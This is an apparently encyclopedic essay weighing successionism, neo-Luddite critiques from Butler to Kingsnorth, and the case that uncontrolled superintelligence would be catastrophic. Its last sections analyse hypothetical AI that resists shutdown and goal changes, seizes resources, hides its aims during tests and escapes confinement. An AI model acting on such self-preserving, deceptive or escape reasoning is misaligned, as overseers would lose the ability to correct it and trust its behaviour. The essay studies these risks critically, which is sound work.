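The successionists are right that if a silicon mind can suffer, its pain matters as much as similar pain in an animal brain. Musk has recalled that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital minds. The philosopher Peter Singer popularised the word by comparing prejudice in favour of one's own species with racism. Someone who says that a world of happy, curious machines would be worthless merely because the machines are not human does seem prejudiced.

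Even if machine successors would be good in themselves, it doesn't follow that they should replace humans. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so machines that had spread through the solar system could leave the whole planet to people and give up very little. De Garis thought artilects were more likely to leave "this provincial little planet" than to stay. So even a person who wants as much good experience in the universe as possible has almost no reason to prefer machines alone to machines and people together. They would need to believe that human lives are worth less than nothing, or that people would somehow prevent the machines from flourishing.

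Another reason to keep humanity is that people often value a particular thing that exists, not just the amount of good it contains. Parents who learned that a different child would have been happier would not want to swap their own child for that one. The essay *Alignment and succession* imagines an engineered forest where the trees grow handholds, the bears never attack, and no insect bites people. It welcomes such a forest, but not as a replacement for all the others.

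Humanity has this kind of value to its own members. Many of the things they work for would also be pointless without future people. Machines might still admire a mathematician's proof, but they would have no use for a cure for malaria or a better way to care for premature babies.

Sutton would call this human-centric, a charge Bernard Williams answered in his essay "The Human Prejudice". Williams argued that the universe has no point of view from which human life could be important or unimportant, so humans can judge its importance only from their own. They need no cosmic justification for wanting their kind to continue. But loyalty to one's own kind can't excuse everything, since racists appeal to it too. It may justify wanting humans to survive alongside the machines, but it wouldn't justify ignoring the machines' suffering.

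### Successors with no inner life

Now suppose the machines are just as capable but feel nothing. They prove theorems, build cities and cross the galaxy without being aware of any of it. Bostrom compared such a world to a "Disneyland without children".

This case separates the three things that successionists say have value. The silent civilization is still a success if intelligence or complexity is enough, but if experience is what matters, the singularity has ended everything good that we know of. The second view seems much more plausible. Hurricanes are complex, but nobody thinks that more of them would make the world better, and it is hard to say whom the theorems would be good for if nobody ever enjoyed or used them. Minsky might answer that a science has value apart from the people in it. Perhaps it has some, but most people would not give up every conscious life to keep it going.

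Successionists therefore need some assurance that the machines would be conscious. Moravec simply believed that machine awareness would develop into something comparable to ours. Minsky argued that philosophers who deny this are assuming a "magical spark" that nobody can detect. He thought that anyone who saw a machine get itself unstuck as flexibly as a person does would certainly consider it conscious. Minsky's argument is a good reply to someone who claims to have proved that machines can never feel, but it doesn't show that any particular machine does. His test has also become less reliable since 1994, because an AI that has learned from human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

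According to the e/acc tenets, nobody needs to worry about intelligent "zombies", because conscious minds would outcompete them. The best reason to think so comes from a commenter on Mowshowitz's post, who argues that we presumably evolved consciousness because it was the shortest route to our abilities. But engineers don't have to take the same route. A pocket calculator does sums that people do consciously, and as far as anyone can tell, it isn't aware of anything.

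The same commenter doubts that fun or happiness gives much of an advantage. This is a serious problem for the accelerationists even if they are right about zombies. Competition rewards minds that get things done, and a miserable mind might get as much done as a happy one. A galaxy of miserable machines would contain more experience than the Earth but would be far worse, so the successors' lives would have to be good as well as conscious.

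Parents can be confident that a baby feels things because its brain and behaviour are much like their own. People don't have this reason for confidence about machines, so if they stepped aside for them, they would be giving up lives they know to be conscious for lives that may not be.

### Successors that came to power by killing

In the third case the machines have the same rich lives as in the first, but they took over by killing everyone. Someone who judged only by the final result and added up lives would find it hard to object. If a trillion machines flourish afterwards, the eight billion people killed amount to less than one per cent of that number.

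Most people would take this as proof that such sums are not the whole of ethics. A successionist can agree and say that the killing would be terribly wrong even though the civilization that followed would be good. People say similar things about countries whose founders committed massacres. On this view, however, the value of the successors doesn't settle whether anyone may bring them about.

Moravec's comparison with children fails here. When one generation follows another, the children don't shorten their parents' lives. A son who murders his parents for their house does wrong even though the house stays in the family. De Garis saw the problem despite his enthusiasm. He said artilects might respect us as their parents, but nobody could be certain of it, and they might think of us as we think of mosquitoes. He had warned in 1990 that a machine that keeps experimenting on its own design might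 change whatever had made it sympathetic to people.

Patel also told Sutton that the Nazis were human, yet we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Kinship doesn't make a successor acceptable if its values are monstrous. He suggested that people should try to give AI good values, as parents do with their children. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but said parents still bring up their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. That seems right, and the comparison with children is more useful here than in Moravec's version because it gives people a responsibility for what the machines become.

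Sutton accepted one important restriction, that change should be voluntary. A couple can have a baby without asking the neighbours because the baby won't replace them, but someone who builds a successor to the whole species can't make that argument. De Garis has his Terrans call the Cosmists "supremely selfish" for putting everybody else's life at risk. Sutton also remarked that most people already have no say over nuclear weapons. That is true, but it doesn't justify denying them a say over machine successors too.

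Something like Russell's vote has taken place. In a 2008 paper also titled "The Artilect War", de Garis reported that he usually asked his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. Generally between 40% and 60% were in favour. People who attend a talk about godlike machines are not a representative sample, and even a large majority could not consent to death on behalf of the minority. Consent is also a problem in the gentler first case, because if each couple freely decided not to have children, humanity could end without anybody having chosen that outcome.

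De Garis's Terrans are no more scrupulous than their enemies, the Cosmists. They would kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people, and would do it early, before the machines became too strong. The same weighing of lives would excuse the machines for killing humans.

### Whether people may control them

If machines could have lives good enough to make them worthy successors, people could also wrong them while still controlling them. The philosopher Alva Noë raised this worry in 2015, when most discussion of the singularity was about how to control superintelligent machines. Controlling a being with interests of its own, unlike controlling a tool, may be a kind of slavery.

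De Garis gave an early list of the difficulties in his 2001 draft. He asked whether switching off a computer that held a copy of a human brain would be murder, and whether experiments on the copy would be vivisection. These questions are easiest to take seriously for a copied brain, because it works like ours, and harder for an AI that works quite differently, since nobody knows what, if anything, would hurt it.

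I. J. Good proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrased in his 1993 essay: treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. Vinge liked the rule but admitted that its benefit was hard to explain. The ordinary golden rule works partly because people can return favours, whereas a superintelligence gains nothing when a farmer is kind to a hen. At most, as Vinge suggested, people who managed to follow the rule would show that the strong can be kind to the weak without getting anything in return. People haven't shown this so far, since they kill more than 70 billion chickens a year for food. The rule also applies to how people treat machines before those machines surpass us, because until then the machines are the inferiors.

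In the abstract of the talk *The future of AI*, Sutton says that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that in both we should avoid centralized control based on fear. But societies restrain even people who have full rights. They quarantine travellers who may be infectious, and they don't let anyone keep a nuclear weapon. Machines with interests could reasonably demand that people not torture them or delete them for convenience. They would have a weaker claim to unlimited power over everyone else, which no human has.

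Engineers might try to avoid the conflict by building machines that enjoy obeying. The machines would not suffer, but many people would be uneasy about this for the same reason they would object to breeding humans who loved being servants. It would be safer not to build machines that might have interests until people know how to recognize and respect those interests. De Garis thought that a permanent ban might be a cosmic crime, but it would have no obvious victim, because a machine that nobody builds is not deprived of anything. Even someone who counts unlived lives as a loss would have little reason to hurry, because if the successors could flourish for a billion years, waiting another century would shorten that time by one ten-millionth.

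## The neo-Luddite case against it

In June 1863, Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, called for an immediate "war to the death" against every machine, even though he expected machines to become successors as admirable as any successionist could want. His letter to a Christchurch newspaper, *Darwin Among the Machines*, describes machines that evolve far faster than animals do. He thought they would eventually surpass people in self-control as well as power, and would know no greed, jealousy or guilt. They would keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and people would probably be better off than in their "present wild state".

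Neo-Luddites think a singularity would be an evil even if the machines did everything their designers intended and kept everyone fed and healthy, because people would still lose their independence and much of what they live for. Most people who fear a singularity fear instead that it will go wrong and that the machines will kill everyone.

### Whether kind treatment is enough

Butler was at least half joking. In his letter, he treats the pocket watch as a small animal descended from the clock, and remarks that people would like nothing better than to see two steam engines produce young. Two years later he sent the same newspaper a letter arguing nearly the opposite, that machines are extra limbs through which humanity develops. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a people destroy every machine less than 271 years old because they fear that machines will become conscious. Danaylov (2025), in *Samuel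 Butler and the Technological Singularity*, calls him the first Luddite philosopher, which seems to take a satirist too literally.

The joke still raises the serious question of whether good treatment would be enough. Butler expected the machines to be kind because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. He admitted that this would hold only until they could reproduce without help. Even if their kindness lasted, many people would still object, for the same reason that the inhabitants of a well-run colony may want independence. They want to govern themselves, even if they would do it less well than their rulers.

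Butler ended by answering the objection that people could no longer destroy their machines. If that were true, he said, it would prove that their servitude had already begun. But dependence alone doesn't prove servitude, because people can't give up wheat either, and few would say that wheat rules them. Dependence becomes servitude when the thing people depend on, or its owner, can make demands. A steam engine can't make demands, though its owner can, but a superintelligence might be able to make them on its own.

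### What technology is for

According to Christianity Today's *Questioning Progress*, the original Luddites left no lasting movement or official creed, and for 180 years their name survived mostly as an insult. Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, tried to rehabilitate the name in 1990 with *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto*. The manifesto says neo-Luddites oppose technologies that destroy lives and communities, not technology as such, and reject the belief that technical development is the same as social progress.

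Glendinning's main claim, which she took from the social critic Jerry Mander, is that technologies are not neutral. The people who pay for a technology shape it to serve their interests, and it goes on serving those interests whoever uses it. Television brings entertainment into the home, but it also gives companies a way to reach every household. She therefore thought it a mistake to judge a technology by one's own experience. Someone who says she couldn't live without her word processor has not considered the workers poisoned in electronics factories, or the companies that gain power by controlling databases. Glendinning wanted people to ask what is lost as well as gained when a technology arrives, and who loses it.

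These are good questions, but her answers are much less careful. She wanted to dismantle nuclear, chemical, genetic, electromagnetic and computer technologies, and television, which she called a "centralized mind-controlling force". Hospitals use nearly all of these technologies. She wanted to replace them with ones that their users could design and understand, such as local solar and wind power.

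She didn't discuss a singularity, but it would fail her test more completely than anything on her list. People can learn how a power station works, but nobody could fully understand a machine that had redesigned itself many times and was far cleverer than its makers. The people who lived under its decisions therefore could not judge or correct them, even if all the decisions were good.

Some neo-Luddites were more relaxed about technology than Glendinning. The historian Theodore Roszak wrote in *In Defense of the Living Earth* that he loved films, thought electricity a marvellous convenience, and typed his essay on a word processor while worrying about where computers would lead. He thought a neo-Luddite could make such compromises. The encyclopedia article *Neo-Luddism* quotes a manifesto from a "Second Luddite Congress" in Ohio in 1996 that describes the movement as leaderless and its resistance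 as passive. When one delegate admitted that he worked for an engineering firm, nobody treated him as an enemy.

Kirkpatrick Sale, a historian of the original Luddites, had a different complaint. He had smashed computers with a sledgehammer in public, and in a 1995 interview (archived in part by Elon University) with Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, he objected to them on moral grounds. He argued that computers help the large forces of our civilization pursue their "pernicious goals" of making money and producing things more efficiently, and that those forces then destroy nature faster than ever.

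Sale's argument implies that an obedient superintelligence could be worse than a disobedient one. If a society is doing harm, a machine that helps it do what it wants will increase the harm. This is a serious objection to the view that the only problem is getting machines to follow instructions. But it depends on Sale's view of what societies want. The same machine would help people who wanted to restore a forest or replace coal, and rich countries have often cleaned up their air and rivers when voters insisted on it. The argument supports changing how people use powerful machines at least as well as it supports refusing to build them.

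Mander judged technology by its record. In a Los Angeles Times report (1992), he recalled a hundred years of promises that technology would bring peace, universal health, equality, leisure and joy, and asked whether it had. It had largely delivered on health, since far fewer children died than a century before. The record on peace and equality is much worse, and these promises depend most on how people treat each other.

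### Kaczynski's argument

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, murdered three people and wounded many others with bombs over 17 years. In 1995 two American newspapers published his long essay under duress, in the hope of ending the attacks. His brother recognized the writing, and the police arrested Kaczynski the following year.

Kaczynski's murders were inexcusable, but they don't make his argument false. Much of it was not original. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul, who never resorted to violence, had argued in 1954 that technology follows its own logic and that society adapts to it, a view now called technological determinism. Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back* reports that Sale called Kaczynski's essay "woodenly written" and "ill-argued" but admitted to sharing many of its views. The essay matters here because Kurzweil and Joy both took part of it seriously.

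In *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski (1995) claims that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad ones. Modern medicine depends on chemistry, physics and computer science, and on a society rich enough to build the equipment. He thought even a cure that came without all this would lead to trouble. If doctors cured diabetes, people with a genetic tendency to it would have more children, the genes would spread, and governments would eventually have to control human heredity. He didn't think a code of medical ethics would help, because whoever wrote it would impose their own values on everyone else. He thought only a complete ban on human genetic engineering would protect freedom, and that no technological society would keep one, because most people would find cures for disease obviously good.

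Kaczynski's diabetes example is weak. The most common form of the disease usually appears after people have had their children, so a cure would do little to spread the genes, and genes whose effects doctors can treat cheaply give little reason for eugenics. His general claim, that the good parts of technology can't be separated from the bad, is better, but it proves less than he wanted. Medicine and nerve gas both need chemistry, yet a country with good hospitals doesn't have to make nerve gas. The claim is more troubling for AI, because a single system good enough at biology to design a drug might also be able to design a poison.

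His second claim is that a technology people are free to refuse often becomes one they have to use. When cars first appeared, nobody had to buy one, and a person on foot lost nothing. Then towns spread out to suit drivers, until many people could no longer walk to work or the shops. Kaczynski imagined the same thing happening with a harmless treatment for stress. If most people took it, employers and schools could demand more of everyone, and in time few people could cope without it. Sensible individual choices would have led to a result nobody chose. McKibben's worry about parents who feel forced to enhance their children follows the same reasoning.

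This is the best part of the essay, and the same pattern now makes it hard to open a bank account without a telephone. But Kaczynski also said that technology can never take a step back unless the whole system falls, and the history of the car is evidence against this. Many Dutch cities have taken streets back from drivers since the 1970s, which has made walking and cycling easier. He also counted the freedoms that people lost and mostly ignored the ones they gained. For example, cars are a burden to people who would rather walk, but a car may be the only way for a disabled person to leave the house.

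The third part concerns intelligent machines. Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. Then either the machines make their own decisions or people keep control of them.

In the first case he thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions brought better results. He didn't expect the machines to seize power, or people to hand it over deliberately. Society would meanwhile grow more complicated, until nobody could make the necessary decisions without the machines. People could not then switch them off, because doing so "would amount to suicide".

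In the second case a tiny elite would control the large systems, and the rest of humanity would be superfluous because nobody needed their work. A ruthless elite might kill them, and a more humane one might persuade them to stop having children. A kind elite would look after everyone and find each person a wholesome hobby. Kaczynski thought that people in this last society might well be happy, after some psychological or biological adjustment, but that they would have become domestic animals. Butler had expected machines to keep people in much the same way, and had pretended to think this an improvement.

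The argument about drift is plausible because it doesn't require anyone to be wicked or foolish. Its weak point is the step from taking advice to losing control. A patient lets a surgeon make decisions for her, but she keeps some control because she can ask another surgeon or refuse the operation. People could try to keep similar powers over machines. Airlines, for example, can make pilots practise flying by hand so they can take over from the autopilot. Such practice takes time and money, though, and a company or an army that skipped it might beat one that didn't. Kaczynski was right that people could drift into dependence, but he gave no good reason to think that they couldn't notice it and accept the expense of avoiding it.

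The argument about elites leaves out the possibility that many people could share control. Kaczynski dismissed this possibility on the grounds that when a decision affects a million people, each has on average only a millionth of the say. The same reasoning would imply that voters are powerless, but they often remove governments together even though none could do so alone, and citizens of a democracy are clearly freer than subjects of a dictator. People can also keep their power when nobody needs their work. Pensioners in rich countries do rather well, partly because they vote. But those countries still need younger people's work, and nobody knows whether democracy would last in a society that didn't need anyone's.

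This case rests on Kaczynski's belief that people need to pursue goals that take real effort, reach at least some of them, and in most cases do so under their own direction. He imagined a man who could have anything just by wishing for it, and predicted that he would enjoy himself at first but end up bored and demoralized. Altman has compared the coming AI to a genie, so the example is now fairly close to what is being advertised. But the example doesn't show that people need hardship. Charles Darwin was rich enough never to need a job, and he still worked for decades on barnacles and evolution. However, Darwin could discover things that nobody else knew, and people who lived alongside a superintelligence might seldom have that chance.

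### Joy and relinquishment

In the autumn of 1998 Joy met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him argue that people would soon become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, recalls that the passage that disturbed him most was about two futures for intelligent machines. Readers learned only when they turned the page that Kaczynski had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy thought he could easily have been the next target. He called the attacks murderous and "criminally insane", but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning and felt he had to answer it.

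Bill Joy showed Kaczynski's passage to friends. Danny Hillis, who had built a famous supercomputer, replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis meant this as comfort, but Kaczynski had given gradual change as the reason nobody would resist. People get used to many things, including some very bad ones, so their acceptance of a merger with machines wouldn't show that it was good for them.

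Joy worried mostly about a different danger, that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and robotics might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a tiny robot could multiply out of control. He also expected that small groups could misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, whereas building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and a large organization. He rejected defensive shields because one strong enough to protect all life on Earth might attack that life by mistake.

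The remaining option was what Joy called relinquishment, giving up certain lines of research because the knowledge itself is too dangerous. His model was biological weapons, which the United States had abandoned without waiting for other countries, having realized that such weapons would be hard to create but easy for others to copy. The treaty of 1972 followed. He admitted that technologies with large commercial uses would be harder to police. Inspectors would have to check companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, people would lose some privacy, and scientists would need a code of ethics and the courage to report colleagues who broke it.

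Joy wrote, with some justification, that he was not a Luddite. He had helped to create the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and co-founded Sun Microsystems, and he thought that the Industrial Revolution had improved everybody's life immeasurably. Glendinning would have dismantled his whole industry, whereas Joy wanted to keep most of it and give up particular kinds of research. Above all, he feared accidents and terrorists. Proof that the new technologies could never escape or fall into the wrong hands would have answered most of his case but none of Glendinning's.

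He did share one of the neo-Luddites' deeper doubts. He suspected that a person downloaded into a machine would no longer be human in any sense we understand, and he didn't think robots would be our children. He also asked whether near-immortality was the right utopia to want, and preferred one built on concern for other people. These objections would apply to a singularity even if nothing went wrong.

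### How much to give up

Kurzweil (2000) replied that October in *Promise and Peril*. He agreed that the dangers were real, and said that he often found himself defending Joy against critics who thought such technologies impossible. He also quoted Kaczynski's passage about medicine and agreed that the benefits and risks of technology are deeply entangled, but he disagreed with Kaczynski about the balance between them. He pointed out that most people two centuries ago had lived short, poor and precarious lives, and doubted that many of their descendants would want to go back.

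Kurzweil's dispute with Joy was about how much technology to give up. Kaczynski would have given up all modern technology, and Joy seemed ready to give up whole fields. Kurzweil would accept only "fine-grained" relinquishment, a ban on specific designs. He supported a proposed guideline against building machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. In a related design, a tiny robot would have to get the instructions for copying itself from a central computer, which could withhold them.

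He had three main reasons for rejecting anything broader:

- Nanotechnology is not one project that somebody could cancel. It is the result of thousands of separate efforts to make things smaller.
- A broad ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would carry it on without rules.
- Cancer patients and others would lose treatments that they badly need, which was also More's complaint against Joy.

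The loss to patients is the strongest of these reasons. The worry about underground work is less convincing, because any terrorists who continued the work would lack universities, investors and open journals, and would probably progress much more slowly.

Kurzweil also found the history of computer viruses reassuring. Defences had kept up with them, and he estimated their damage at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers. This comparison works for harms that people can recover from, but it is little help in judging a single disaster that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits.

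Kurzweil's two main points are also in some tension. If the good and bad parts of technology are as entangled as he says, it is not obvious how engineers can remove just the bad designs. He could answer that good and bad are entangled across a whole field but often not within a single design. This is reasonable for tiny robots, since a robot that cleans arteries doesn't need to be able to reproduce in the wild. The answer is harder to apply to superintelligence. Developers could give up AI that rewrites itself without human approval, which would be a narrow ban in Kurzweil's sense. But Glendinning and Kaczynski objected to machines that people depend on and can't understand, and no small change of design would remove that objection, because the purpose of a superintelligent machine is to be highly intelligent.

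Other critics thought that relinquishment, whether broad or narrow, was hopeless. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* records the objection of Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, that people still can't agree whether cars have been good for society, and yet Joy wanted them to judge technologies that didn't exist. This is a fair warning against confident promises as well as confident bans, but people can refuse a technology that might kill them all without knowing whether it is good on balance. In an essay for the Extropy Institute, More added that six billion people would never give the technologies up voluntarily, and that forcing them to would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". Joy had partly admitted this danger when he wrote about lost privacy. Anyone who opposes a singularity to protect freedom has to be especially careful about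 it, since a ban that needed constant surveillance could destroy that freedom.

### Sale's bet with Kelly

The neo-Luddite claim that optional technologies become compulsory can be checked against cases, so it is unfair to say, as critics sometimes do, that neo-Luddites describe horrors and offer no arguments. The criticism fits Sale better. In Elon University's *Interview with the Luddite*, he said his optimism rested on the "certainty" that civilization would collapse. His book on the Luddites had given it a few decades at most. When Kelly asked him for a date, Sale settled on 2020, and Kelly pulled out a cheque for $1,000.

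Kelly bet that in 2020 the world would not be "even close" to a convergence of three disasters. Sale accepted, and the two men gave their cheques to William Patrick, who had edited books by both of them. Patrick ruled on the last day of 2020, and *Concluding our 25-year Bet* (Kelly, 2021) includes his full ruling.

| Disaster | What Sale had described in 1995 | Patrick's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Economic collapse | The dollar, yen and mark worthless, and a slump far worse than that of the 1930s | Kelly won |
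| War between rich and poor | The poorest fifth in revolt, and poor nations rising against rich ones | A toss-up, with an edge to Sale |
| Environmental disaster | Australia unlivable because of the ozone hole, and Africa because of new diseases | Sale won |

Patrick gave the bet to Kelly because the wording required all three disasters to converge, but he called the result "a squeaker" and "not much cause for celebration". Sale would not accept that he had lost. That year he had published a book arguing that the collapses had already begun, according to BookTrib's *The Collapse of 2020 by Kirkpatrick Sale* (2020). Kelly called Sale a cad in a remark to the journalist Steven Levy, quoted in Rad Geek's *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad* (2021). Sale declined Kelly's offer to bet $2,000 on the next 25 years.

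Patrick was generous to Sale on the environment. He counted fires, floods and melting ice in Sale's favor. These were all serious, but Australia was plainly still livable, and governments had agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Sale's forecast failed by his own measures, and his refusal to admit it is a reason to distrust his later forecasts.

Losing his bet with Kelly undermined Sale's forecast much more than his moral case. Sale expected a collapse to stop technology before it went much further, and a civilization that had collapsed in 2020 could hardly have produced a singularity soon afterwards. The loss took away that reason for optimism, but it didn't refute his complaint that computers help people pursue bad goals. Kelly won because people had coped with their problems better than Sale expected. That is some evidence that they will cope with new ones,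 though nobody has yet had to cope with a machine smarter than they are.

### The religious pattern

Both camps tell stories that look religious. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. He found the same belief that the present world is deeply flawed, that a new one will soon replace it, and that people will enter it in purified bodies, with mind uploading taking the place of resurrection in Moravec's and Kurzweil's versions.

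In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, the sociologist and transhumanist James Hughes (2012) finds promises of a perfect society and much longer life in Jewish, Christian and Buddhist prophecy, including a Buddhist text in which people live for 80,000 years. Enlightenment writers kept these hopes but expected science to fulfil them. Hughes thinks that most Singularitarians also expect some people to be "left behind", as in the Christian Rapture, while they and other well-connected enthusiasts join the superintelligence. Kurzweil has joked about the likeness to religion by printing a picture of himself as a street prophet. Most Singularitarians angrily reject the comparison, saying that they rely on evidence, expect a natural event that people will cause, and promise no revenge on unbelievers.

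Neo-Luddites often tell the same story with the values reversed. In their version, people once lived in harmony with nature and each other, the Industrial Revolution was the fall, and a collapse will soon sweep the corrupt world away and let the survivors live properly. Sale's certainty about the collapse fits this story well. Glendinning borrowed from the secular prophecy of Marx and Engels when she ended her manifesto by telling readers that they had "a world to gain". Hughes observes that secular catastrophists, as well as apocalyptic Christians, have worked human enhancement into their visions of the end. He fears that violence could follow when every side believes humanity's fate is at stake.

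None of this refutes either side, because a claim can resemble a myth and still be true. During the Cold War many people described nuclear war in the language of Armageddon, though the warheads were real. One has to study machines to find out whether they will surpass people, and think about what makes lives go well to judge whether people would be worse off.

If people in many cultures are drawn to stories in which the world is about to be transformed, some will believe such stories on thin evidence. So the fact that many intelligent people expect a singularity or a collapse is weaker evidence that one is coming than it would otherwise be. Precise dates deserve particular suspicion, especially when they fall just within the forecaster's expected lifetime.

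### Neo-Luddites on present AI

Some recent opponents of AI are open about the religious pattern. The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, a former environmental campaigner who became an Orthodox Christian, published *Against the Machine* in 2025. He uses "the Machine" to mean a system of technology, money and central power, which he thinks is cutting people off from their past, their communities, the places where they live, and God. He takes seriously the idea that AI is a spiritual force entering the world through computers. Readers who don't share his religion have no reason to accept that idea, but much of his complaint doesn't depend on it. They could still think that life needs roots and that a singularity would destroy them.

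Brian Merchant, an American journalist, is closer in outlook to the weavers of the 1810s. In 2025 he collected accounts from workers who said that AI had taken or worsened their jobs, for a series called "AI Killed My Job". In his reading, the original Luddites objected to employers who used machinery to cut wages and replace skilled workers, not to machinery in general, and they would have wanted a say in how it was used. Someone who holds this view might welcome very capable machines if workers shared in the control and the profits, so it is an objection to the present owners of AI more than to a singularity.

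Kingsnorth advises people to draw lines in their own lives and refuse some technologies altogether. This is much easier to defend than a ban because it requires nothing of anyone else, but it faces the problem Kaczynski described with cars. A person can refuse an AI assistant today with little inconvenience, but if schools, employers and doctors come to assume that everyone has one, refusing it could mean giving up a career or good medical care. Communities that have kept to such refusals for generations, like the Amish, decide together which technologies to allow, so a member without a car still has neighbours close enough to reach by horse.

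## The case that uncontrolled superintelligence would be a catastrophe

Six years before Good set the condition that an ultraintelligent machine be "docile enough" to help people control it, he described the danger more openly in a lecture at IBM. In that lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) said that machines that designed better machines might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, writes that Alan Turing, Good's wartime colleague, expected as early as 1951 that machines would at some stage "take control".

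Good had claimed that human survival depended on building a superintelligent machine early. In a short account of his life, written for a computing award in 1998, he returned to that claim and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". The film-maker James Barrat, who received a copy from a friend of Good's after Good died, reports this in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

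Vinge thought Good had failed to pursue the most disturbing consequence of his own idea, which was that a machine that intelligent would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits. He thought extinction might not be the worst form of the "pretty bad" future he feared. Superhuman minds would still have uses for minds about as able as ours, perhaps as components of larger machines. Some of these might be the closest thing left to humans, but so devoted to one task that a person like that would be put in a mental hospital today.

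The people who turned this worry into a full argument mostly share the optimists' hopes. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and was studying threats to humanity's existence by 2001, according to the profile *The Misfit Prodigy*. His best-selling book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). The best-known current statement of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

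The argument is that a machine can be extremely intelligent without having good aims. Whatever its aims, it will usually achieve more of them if it has more resources and nobody can correct it. Nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence the right aims. If people build one anyway, the likely result is disaster, even though nobody involved wished harm.

### Intelligence without good aims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the first premise the orthogonality thesis. He thinks that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might therefore care about nothing except calculating the digits of pi.

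Yudkowsky supports this with a thought experiment in *Orthogonality Thesis*. Suppose an alien offered people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they made. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would also remember to grow food, since workers need to eat to make paperclips. The planning would be the same for someone who valued paperclips for their own sake.

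Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* sets out the weak form of the claim, which is only that an agent of this kind is possible. That is hard to deny. Even an economist sceptical of Yudkowsky's wider argument agreed in a reply at Econlib (2016) that AIs are not "automatically nice".

But a machine can be possible without being likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk defend the modest claim that an intelligent AI could have almost any aim, then rely on the much bolder claim that an AI's intelligence has almost no relation to its aims. The complaint is reasonable. Somebody could build a car that only turned left, but nobody worries about buying one, because carmakers choose what to build and then test it. The orthogonality thesis removes one reason for confidence, the belief that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be too wise to do harm. The argument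 for catastrophe depends mostly on whether AI companies can choose an AI's aims as reliably as carmakers choose how a car steers.

### Why almost any aim could be dangerous

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. The machine that cares only about digits of pi has a reason to stay on, because it will calculate no more digits if somebody switches it off. Its present goal also gives it a reason to prevent anyone from replacing that goal with a kinder one, because it would then stop working on pi. It could calculate more digits with more computers, more energy and better technology, so it has a reason to acquire them. It could have a reason to harm people even if it did not hate them, because they might interfere and their bodies and cities consist of matter that it could use.

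Giving a machine a modest goal may not prevent a catastrophe. A machine that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then keep using more resources to check the count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the machine would have no reason to stop if checking had no downside and it had nothing else to do. An engineer could probably solve this case by telling it to stop once it was 99% sure, but somebody would have to think of that before the machine started.

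An agent may have a reason to do something and still not do it, and Bostrom himself gives exceptions. An agent might change its own goals, and let others verify the change, to win their trust. One that faced equally powerful rivals, or had no easy way to get resources, might gain little from expanding. The argument therefore applies fully only to a machine that could take things more easily than it could trade for them. Until a machine could do that, it would have reason to cooperate, and Bostrom warns that its behaviour could take a "sinister turn" as soon as cooperation stopped serving its goals. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence than we would like, but it is still some evidence, because a machine would need considerable skill to hide its aims from people looking for them.

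Some people hope that trade would protect us even then, because David Ricardo showed that a country that is worse at making everything can still gain by trading with a better one. Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Ricardo's law did not save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived. Both sides do better by trading than by ignoring each other, but a horse's work may be worth less than its feed, and the stronger side may gain more by taking the pasture than by trading.

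He also rejects the argument that machines would spare the Earth because it receives so little of the sun's energy. The same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and a billionaire won't usually give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. But some billionaires give away a great deal, so a machine that cared even slightly about people might leave them their planet, though somebody would first have to make sure that it cared.

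### Whether anyone can choose the aims

Vinge considered two ways to make a superhuman machine safe without relying on its goodwill. The first was to lock it up and use only its results. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. At that speed, one hour for the masters would give the prisoners 114 years to plan an escape. The second was to build in rules, but Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able, so competition would favour people who left them out.

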